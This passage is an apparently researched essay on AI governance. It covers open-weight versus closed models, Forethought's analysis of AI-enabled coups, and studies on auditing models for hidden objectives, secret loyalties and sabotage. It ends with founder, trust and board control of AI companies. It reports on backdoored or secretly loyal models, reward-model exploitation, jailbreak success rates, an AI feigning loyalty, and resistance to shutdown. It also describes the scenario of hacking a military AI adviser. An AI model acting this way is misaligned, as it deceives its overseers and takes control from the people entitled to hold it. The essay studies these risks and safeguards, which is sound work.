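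Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed for investors on 26 October, gives some independent reason to believe that the training delay is real. In it, the company said it had chosen to postpone pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which fits Amodei's claim that the delay is costly.

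Outsiders have no comparable reason to trust the 14-day rule. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further than a voluntary promise by letting regulators block a company's internal training or deployment as well as its commercial releases.

### Open-weight models as a way out

A customer who runs an open-weight model on its own computers need not worry about a cancelled contract, a retirement date or an unannounced update. Many businesses have chosen open-weight models for this reason, or because they are cheap. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026 models from Chinese developers, who lead in open-weight models, handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Customers without their own hardware can also benefit, because any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and competition pushes the price towards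 the cost of computing.

Customers who choose open-weight models give up some capability in return. A September 2026 Mozilla report, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The best models have been gaining 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, so a four-month lag is equivalent to about 5 points. A firm that uses AI to sort its email might never notice that difference, but it might matter to a bank trying to find security flaws before attackers do.

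The gap in the particular ability a customer needs can be larger than the average gap. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in 2025. Estimates of the lag also can't fully account for models that developers haven't released. If a developer uses a new model privately for four months before releasing it, the best open-weight model could be eight months, or about 10 points, behind what the developer has.

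Even if the weights of a large open-weight model are free, a hospital that can't afford enough chips to run it has to rent access from a hosting company, which could raise its prices or cut the hospital off. The hospital is still better off than with a closed model, because it can move to another host and keep the same model.

A downloaded model also doesn't improve by itself. Its user can keep it forever, but can't keep up with competitors unless somebody publishes a better one. American companies release open-weight models irregularly, and Chinese companies could stop releasing them. The Manhattan Institute says that Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to distil American frontier models. If American companies release less or get better at preventing distillation, open-weight models may fall further behind.

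The developer's training choices still affect people who use an open-weight model. In a 2025 US government evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to defeat its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that another DeepSeek model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics such as Tibet. Open release alone does not explain such weaknesses, since OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

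The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes a way to make American open-weight releases more dependable. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against threats such as theft and distillation. Under the proposal, companies that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a schedule that customers could plan around, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

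The proposal might also make an antitrust exemption less worrying. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let AI companies form a "safety cartel". Scheduled releases would give customers an alternative if companies cooperating on security began to collude against them.

The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the model's trained refusals. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable but does let it answer questions it would otherwise refuse. She doubts that the benefits to security researchers outweigh the harm. Closed developers have commercial reasons to agree with her, since open-weight models undercut their prices, but that doesn't make the danger less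 real. An evaluation that tested a model only with its refusals intact would miss much of the risk.

The Manhattan Institute accepts that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the developers' intellectual property. For hacking abilities, there may at times be no such models. But if Chinese open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on those tasks, withholding an American one provides months of protection at most. Defenders can use those months to repair flaws, as Glasswing's partners did with Mythos. Under the safest version of the schedule, developers would therefore release a model's weights only once comparable abilities were openly available elsewhere. That would give customers a more dependable supplier but always leave them somewhat behind the frontier.

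## How control of an AI system could be used to seize power

Being a few months behind the frontier is a commercial problem for most customers, but it becomes a political problem if the people with the best models use them to take over a government. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how they might do it. The report was published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. It concerns systems far beyond the AI of that time, which would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders think such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. AI hacking abilities have advanced quickly since then, as Anthropic's Mythos showed in spring 2026.

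### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In an interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast in August 2025, Davidson cites Ghana, where a military government eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. In established democracies, plotters seldom take power in the first place, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

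Advanced AI could do the jobs of the workers and officials a ruler depends on. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain in their use of computing power, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Robots would allow AI to do physical work too. A general strike would put little pressure on a ruler whose factories and ministries could run without the strikers.

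AI systems that replace people may not share their scruples. A human soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd regardless of training, but a robot will refuse only if its developers successfully trained it to. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

Forethought expects very few people to control the best AI systems. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, and one developer may pull far ahead once AI can do AI research. Developers and governments will probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public. Executives who replace their researchers with AI may become the only people in the company with full access to it.

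If all this is right, one person could command work and force that used to require thousands of willing people. That person wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson relies here on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis each tries to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army goes along. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces can be enough, even if most of the others would have preferred the old government.

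### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely. The AI systems in an institution might be openly loyal to its leader, they might have a hidden loyalty to someone, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

Open loyalty can arise without a plot. Leaders have real authority, so it seems reasonable to train AI to obey them. This becomes dangerous when an order conflicts with the law, or when two branches of government disagree about what the law is. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival. They are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first.

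In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The model might do so only in one narrow situation, or it might look for opportunities in everything it does. Researchers have produced narrow examples for study, but the broader kind probably doesn't exist yet. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, though they may acquire them soon.

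Exclusive access is dangerous even if the AI has no special loyalty to anyone. A person with sole use of an AI that is outstanding at strategy or hacking has an advantage over every opponent. Programmes that restrict a model to chosen partners, such as Glasswing, give those partners a mild version of this advantage.

The head of an AI company has no authority over soldiers but a great deal over how AI systems are trained. If the company replaced its senior engineers with AI systems that carry out any legal instruction, nobody would be left to object to an instruction that was legal but unethical. That could include an instruction to make models secretly loyal to the company head, which Forethought points out may not be illegal. The head could also demand unmonitored use of the best model, on the grounds that monitoring slows down work. If secretly loyal models later ran weapons or government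 offices, the company head would control those weapons and offices without holding any public post. In Forethought's most extreme scenario, a government tries to break up a company that has automated its own factories, and the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of drones.

A head of state gains less from AI systems with hidden loyalties, because people already expect the government's systems to follow the government's orders. The greater danger is that AI replaces officials who might have delayed, leaked or refused an order, including some in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers that it now lacks the staff to use, for instance by prosecuting only its opponents. Exclusive access to an AI system that gives excellent political advice would help the government win elections and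 find loopholes in the constitution.

Davidson calls the end of this process an executive coup. His main example without AI is Venezuela, where it took many years. He thinks countries such as China and Russia are at very high risk of an AI-enabled version because their leaders have already removed most of the obstacles.

Senior officers planning a coup already command troops, but they need the rest of the military not to interfere. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most military staff rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into the system and make it tell everyone that a coup has broad support. This serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but more effectively, because the AI adviser reaches each officer privately and they already trust it.

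The three conditions also reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI could replace the staff who would notice someone tampering with a model to give it a hidden loyalty. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI may also be able to plant a loyalty that no auditor has the tools to find.

### Searching for a hidden loyalty

Researchers test auditors by giving them a model with a deliberately hidden flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to get high scores from the automated system that rates a model's answers during training, even by exploiting that system's flaws. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages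 with the model, much as a customer does, did not find it.

Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the teams may have differed in skill. AI auditors can make many more attempts. Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that took on the same puzzle. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings. The agents' success depended heavily on tools that examine the model's internal workings and one that searches its training data. These rates may be too high because the researchers had also used this puzzle while developing the agents.

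*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) suggests that access to a model's internals doesn't always help an investigator find hidden behaviour. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internals did less well, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator often didn't use a tool enough, or couldn't turn what it found into the right hypothesis.

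Even so, chat access is not enough. Many chat products don't let users submit raw text in this way, so the best method still needs the developer's cooperation. The *AuditBench* investigator also had no training data to search, and the best tools lost most of their advantage on the hardest group of models.

The scoring was also generous, because the investigator made ten guesses about each model and one correct guess counted as success. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false alarm could delay a harmless model or ruin someone's career.

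Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an Anthropic researcher two harmless models, three they had trained to sabotage the company's work, and an AI auditing agent to help. The researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. None of the saboteurs had been taught to hide, which a model with a real hidden loyalty would presumably do.

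Narrow loyalties may be even harder to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their own paper, describes a 2026 experiment by Lamerton and Roger with models that favoured someone only under specific conditions. Auditors who couldn't look inside the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

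*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay from May 2026, argues that a hidden loyalty is easier to look for than a goal that a model has picked up by accident, because it must benefit someone in particular. The essay estimates that auditors should check first for loyalty to about 25 people, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to the training systems brings the number to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could test how a model behaves when each of these people has something to gain, but they would probably miss a loyalty that appeared only in a situation they hadn't thought of.

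Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and a record of every change to it. That seems right despite the *AuditBench* results, because a record of who changed what could reveal tampering that inspecting the model misses.

### Making a coup harder

One safeguard is a model specification that prohibits AI systems from helping anyone seize power. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty or bypass a developer's security. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution goes some way towards this by telling Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

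Extending the rule to the developer matters because the developer's leaders are among the people most likely to try to seize power. But they control the training that is supposed to make the model follow the rule. Employees often have access to versions of a model with few safeguards, which may not follow the rule at all. Forethought therefore suggests that developers log all use of such versions, require several people to approve access, or avoid creating them. Security has to protect against the developer's most senior executives as well as outsiders.

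A model may also fail to recognise a power grab. Lobbying, legal research and campaign messages are part of normal politics, and a plot might be visible only across many conversations. Forethought recommends that developers review patterns of use over time, taking account of each user's job. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that a plotter who relies on AI researchers has to give them instructions. Reading those instructions may be much easier than checking the work of an AI system more capable than its overseers.

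Governments can protect themselves by buying from several suppliers. If one supplier's weapons or advisers have a hidden loyalty, the others can still resist. This fails if all the suppliers build their products with the same developer's model, so Forethought wants the underlying AI to come from several developers too. Models from rival companies could also check one another's work, since whoever corrupted one is unlikely to have corrupted them all. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* supports such checks but doubts they will work for long. It says one company will more likely than not pull ahead, leaving no equal to check its models.

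Another safeguard is to share powerful abilities with more than one group. Forethought would share strategic advice widely or, where that is too risky, at least with all political parties and some foreign governments. It would give hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems. It would not share military abilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee their development and use, including any weapons research by private companies. Sharing dangerous abilities makes misuse by criminals or foreign states more likely, but limiting them to one person or office creates the greatest risk of a coup. For the same reason, Forethought opposes merging the leading developers into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers.

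Forethought proposes that nobody should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup alone. Orders could pass through many human officers, each commanding a few machines, or require several people's approval. The weapons could also have a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

A powerful leader might remove these protections before using the AI. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI supplier without the supplier's agreement, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It adds that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would act if a coup were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards. This is plausible, and it means that even imperfect safeguards are useful. Forethought also argues that everyone should support the protections because nobody knows who will be in a position to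 seize power. This argument is less convincing, because today's presidents and heads of AI companies can make a good guess about who that will be.

### Would it work?

Sienicki and Sienicki object that concentrated power does not by itself lead to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that AI would replace the people who now do the correcting. But AI would have to replace many of them before anyone stopped the process, and several groups have strong reasons to try to stop it.

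Rival developers and other states could resist an attempt to seize power. The leading US companies have similarly capable AI, so a company that attacked its own government would face opponents with AI nearly as good. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but still serious with several. A lead of a few months could become enormous if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Rivals also can't resist a plot they don't know about.

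Competition between AI companies protects a country less well against its own head of state. Davidson thinks a few competing companies could be in a weak position if the government demanded AI without safeguards. Other countries might object, but they rarely intervene to stop a leader from gradually dismantling a democracy.

Physical force still needs people and equipment. Davidson doesn't expect one general-purpose model to control every robot and drone. A modern military would use hundreds of specialised systems, and its contractors would have people or other AI models to review the designs. Hiding a loyalty in so many systems and getting it past those reviews might be too difficult, which he calls a reason for hope.

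A secret private army seems even less likely. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But even cheap robots need factories, materials and electricity, and it would be hard to hide enough of them to fight a national army. These obstacles would do little to prevent an executive coup, in which a leader takes control of courts, elections and officials and may never need to use force.

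A plotter also needs AI that will hand over the power it seizes, and such AI may not exist. Training could produce a system that pretends to be loyal while pursuing its own goals. Forethought replies that a coup could still succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. A comment on the Alignment Forum's *AI-enabled coups* page suggests that attempting a coup would make it easier for the AI to do this, because most people would oppose the coup and the plotter couldn't use them to monitor the AI. This risk should frighten a sensible plotter, and Davidson agrees that worries about disloyal AI would make company leaders hesitate. Everyone else would lose power whether the plotter or the AI ended up in control.

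AI that refuses its lawful controllers would also be dangerous. A legitimate order can look illegal to a system that has only some of the facts, and in a constitutional crisis both sides claim to be acting lawfully. Forethought admits that people may not trust AI to make such judgements in war. It tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any armed uprising.

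The danger of a refusal depends on what the AI does next. If it only stops, its controllers can ask people to do the job, or switch the system off and retrain it. Forethought also wants AI to alert independent overseers when someone asks for help with a coup, which would make a mistaken refusal more harmful. A system that resisted being switched off would be worse still, since it would be taking power from the people entitled to hold it.

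An AI system's refusal to take part in a coup stops a leader from using that system to seize power, but it doesn't defend the government against a plotter who controls other systems. Davidson points out that if a tenth of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the rest did nothing in a crisis, the plotter could win.

### How likely is it?

In the August 2025 interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an undated podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, gives a 10% chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. Davidson's estimate for AI itself taking over is about the same.

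Davidson's reasoning in the AXRP interview shows that the 10% estimate is rough. He thinks it fairly likely that a handful of companies will develop superintelligent AI, that their leaders will face few effective checks, and that those leaders will use AI to increase their influence. He is less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as planting a hidden loyalty, or that the plan would work. He suggests about 40% for each of these last two steps, or 16% for both. The likelier steps must then have a combined probability of about 60% to give 10% overall.

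If the two doubtful steps had a probability of 20% each, the result would be about 2.5%. At 60% each, it would be over 20%. Davidson also wondered during the interview whether his figure was too low, because a coup could come from either a company or the government and perhaps he should add the two risks. There is no record of similar events to help choose between these numbers. Even 2.5% would be a high risk of losing a democracy, and most of the proposed safeguards would be a far smaller burden than that risk.

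## How founders, boards and trusts hold control of AI companies

Whether a developer adopts and keeps such safeguards depends on who can overrule its executives. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect directors, and the directors appoint a chief executive. Shareholders don't vote on training runs or releases. If they dislike how the company trains its models, they can elect different directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive.

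Shares normally carry one vote each, so an investor who owns a tenth of a company has a tenth of the votes. None of the leading US developers follows this rule, and at each of them a few people can override the investors who supplied most of the money.

### How votes come apart from ownership

The most common method is to give founders shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns a fraction $a$ of a company in shares with $k$ votes each, while everyone else's shares carry one vote each. The founder has a majority of the votes when $ka > 1 - a$, or $a > 1/(k+1)$. With ten votes a share, 9.1% of the company is enough. If half of the other shares carry no votes, the founder needs only 4.8%.

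Founders with ten-vote shares still lose influence as they sell, because the shares usually become ordinary ones when someone else buys them. To avoid this, the company's charter, its founding legal document, can give one special share a fixed percentage of all votes or the right to elect certain directors, so the holder has the same power however many ordinary shares the company issues. A nonprofit can control a business the same way, by holding the right to appoint its directors.

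### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and a trust hold control through two special shares. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust holds the only Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors.

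Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can direct it. The founders also vote their own Class A shares individually. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts these at 1.6% of the total votes per founder. Together with the Class F share, this gives the seven about 61% of the votes if they all agree. Amazon has a stake of about 14.7%. It owns 1.92 billion Class N shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and that class has no ordinary votes.

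The founders' majority lets them choose three directors. Two are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported in September that Anthropic had not yet named the third.

The other four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They have included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees' independence should help them balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

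The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The four directors it elects could, since they are a majority of the board, and the trust could replace them if they refused. To stop a dangerous training run against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would therefore have to persuade those directors or replace them while the run continued.

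Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter. The founders and the trust's directors can therefore each block a sale that the other group wants.

The founders' special share can end. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A founder can lose membership by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. According to The Straits Times, founders' successors also count towards the minimum, so the arrangement could outlast the founders.

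Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that the founders keep their special votes as long as they together hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they owned at the listing. They could therefore sell 98% of those shares and still outvote everyone else.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a business to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%. It controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove directors.

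The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, allowed the change on several conditions. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

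On paper, the Foundation has more power over its company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, because the Foundation chooses the whole board. But Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the company's board approved a reckless release, most of the people entitled to replace that board would have approved the release themselves. The committee's separate chair is a useful exception, but one person can't outvote the others.

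Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement's conditions if investors disliked them enough to lower the share price in a stock market listing. He is less worried about OpenAI removing the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the Foundation still has its safety duties and its veto.

### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

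Control of xAI is simpler. SpaceX owns it, and Elon Musk has a majority of SpaceX's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He kept that majority when SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk can decide how xAI should train Grok without persuading six co-founders, and no trust chooses most of the directors.

Musk owned an estimated 42% of SpaceX before it absorbed xAI. If he still owns around 40% and nobody else has shares with ten votes each, he casts about 87% of the votes. If other insiders also have such shares, he casts less.

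Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also have shares that carry ten votes each. The table compares the controllers. The figures for Meta and Alphabet are approximate and date from 2025. The last column uses a formula explained below.

| Company | Controller | Power | Share of company owned | Private benefit that outweighs a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, plus about 11% from their own shares | 12.6% | $1.26 billion |
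| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None | Any |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all directors | About 26% in October 2025 | $2.6 billion, if it must go to the Foundation |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Majority of votes | About 40% (estimate) | $4 billion |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes | About 13% | $1.3 billion |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% of votes | About 12% | $1.2 billion |

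### Why a small stake matters

Suppose a decision would cost a company an amount $L$ but give its controller a benefit $B$ that other shareholders don't receive. A controller who owns a fraction $a$ of the company bears only $aL$ of the loss, and so gains from the decision whenever $B > aL$. The benefit could be a contract for another business that the controller owns, political influence, or the first use of a model that nobody else can access.

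Anthropic's founders own about 12.6% of the company ($a$), or 9.3% counting options and other rights to future shares. The holdings that Financial Express lists add up to about 1.67 billion shares after the sale, and Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* values them at $138.9 billion, which fits that total. A valuation of $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies about 13.3 billion shares of all kinds, and options and other rights raise that to about 18 billion. The often-repeated figure of 3.2% per founder, which would put their combined ownership at 22%, is a share of Class A alone.

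The seven founders together own 12.6% of Anthropic, so they would gain from a decision that cost the company $10 billion if it brought them more than $1.26 billion. But only four of them need to agree, and four founders own about 7.2%, so those four would need to gain just over $720 million between them. That is still harder to arrange than a benefit for one person, because four people must want it and any of the other three might object publicly.

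The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, but their stake could later fall to about 0.25% of the company, the minimum that Sloan reports. At that level, a private benefit of $25 million would offset their share of a $10 billion loss. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, though the pledges are voluntary and revocable. The pledges wouldn't change their incentives if they cared as much about the donations as about the money they kept, but if they cared only about the money they kept, they would behave as if they owned 2.5%.

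A controller with a small stake also bears less of the cost of caution. If delaying a model costs Anthropic $10 billion and mainly protects outsiders, the founders bear $1.26 billion and other investors pay the rest. Founders who care about safety can therefore choose more of it than investors would. The formula doesn't predict whether they will use that freedom for the public or for themselves.

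Musk's larger stake gives him more reason to avoid decisions that hurt SpaceX's investors, but it protects users much less. Even a sole owner, with $a = 1$, would consider harm to users only if it cost the company money, for example because customers left or won compensation. Shareholders may also be able to sue a controller who takes a private benefit at the company's expense, but most people affected by an AI system own no shares in its developer.

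### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. The board had no duty to increase investors' profits and had the formal power to dismiss him without asking them.

Investors had no vote, but Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had the money and computers to hire OpenAI's staff. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many also held valuable equity in OpenAI, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes, and the crisis put the company's valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Altman returned after five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

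The board never lost its legal right to keep Altman out after dismissing him, but it did lose practical control of the company. If it had used that right, it might have been left with hardly any staff while the company's research continued at Microsoft under Altman.

The directors' reasons for removing Altman remain disputed. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Its distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it sounds, because a board can have good safety reasons for wanting an honest chief executive even when no particular product worries it.

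Musk sued OpenAI's leaders, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. In that case, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that he had given the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo's evidence came from another executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever admitted relying on second-hand accounts. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He also said that, while Altman was out, there were discussions of a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI.

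Other former directors testified that Altman had misled them. A jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but the case was about OpenAI's change from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. The testimony helps explain why the dismissal failed. The directors had prepared a case against Altman but had not secured employees' support, and they gave employees little reason to accept the decision.

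Anthropic's investors and customers immediately asked whether the same thing could happen there. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, saying she could see it happening.

Hadfield's view is more persuasive now than it was in 2023, when the trust elected one of five directors. The trust's four directors could now dismiss Amodei even if all seven founders objected, and the founders could not vote those directors out. The founders would still run much of the company and could ask employees to resist. The outcome would depend heavily on whom the staff followed, as it did at OpenAI.

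### Can self-appointed guardians protect the public?

The argument for insulating a developer from its investors is that they may want to release a profitable model that endangers people who own no shares, and they can replace directors who refuse. Directors whom investors can't remove are freer to delay its release. Anthropic warns share buyers in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests over the short, medium or long term.

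A common objection is that the people guarding an AI company's mission will do too little to protect it. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars from investors and the loyalty of employees who own shares, so guardians may give in to both groups even when nobody can remove them. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians may also do too much. Guardians answer to nobody, and it is hard to reward them for serving humanity well because there is no agreed measure of success. They may harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

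In the formula, guardians with no shares have $a = 0$, so any benefit to them, including the satisfaction of taking a stand, outweighs their share of any financial loss to the company. Fried and Reiter apply similar reasoning to the founders of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, who had an incentive to support a political cause whenever their satisfaction outweighed their share of the lost profit.

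Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever ran the business but agreed that nine of the eleven directors would choose their own successors, and that the board would protect the brand and its social mission. Unilever and the board settled their disputes privately for two decades. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory whose loss would have devastated a Vermont town.

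In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold in the occupied territories. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, objected. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the dispute led to years of lawsuits. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the Israeli company permanent rights to continue the sales the board had wanted to end. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

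Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement. The announcement probably didn't cause all of that loss, because investors also disliked Unilever's attempt to buy a large consumer health business in January 2022. But the directors failed to achieve their own aim, however much of the loss the announcement caused.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors tried to remove a chief executive they didn't trust, and he returned with a board friendlier to him. Several of the researchers who cared most about safety later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. If the directors wanted to make OpenAI more cautious, they seem to have made it less so.

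This is a serious warning, but two failures can't show how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter also judge them mainly by their most visible conflicts. The public may never learn that a board persuaded a company to delay a dangerous release, just as few people noticed the dispute over the Vermont factory. No one can know how OpenAI would have behaved if its directors had not fired Altman. Fried was also an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper, which is another reason for some caution.

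Unilever could separate itself from an awkward ice cream brand with little loss to the public. But if an AI company's investors remove its guardians, the public may lose the only people inside the company with both the authority and the duty to stop a release. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI may be much more dangerous than ice cream, and they don't claim to know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians.

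If one developer's guardians, the people who can override its investors, refuse a profitable but dangerous opportunity, a developer without guardians can take it. Sutskever and Murati both founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither gave guardians the power to override investors. Guardians at one or two companies therefore can't replace rules that apply to every developer.

The character of a company's leaders may matter more than its governance structure. An article on LexBlog compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Defense Department in February 2026. Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had more elaborate protections for its mission, did not visibly resist. The article attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership. One episode is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that a structure can protect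 leaders who want to refuse without ensuring that a company's leaders will refuse.

### Investors' power over Anthropic's trust

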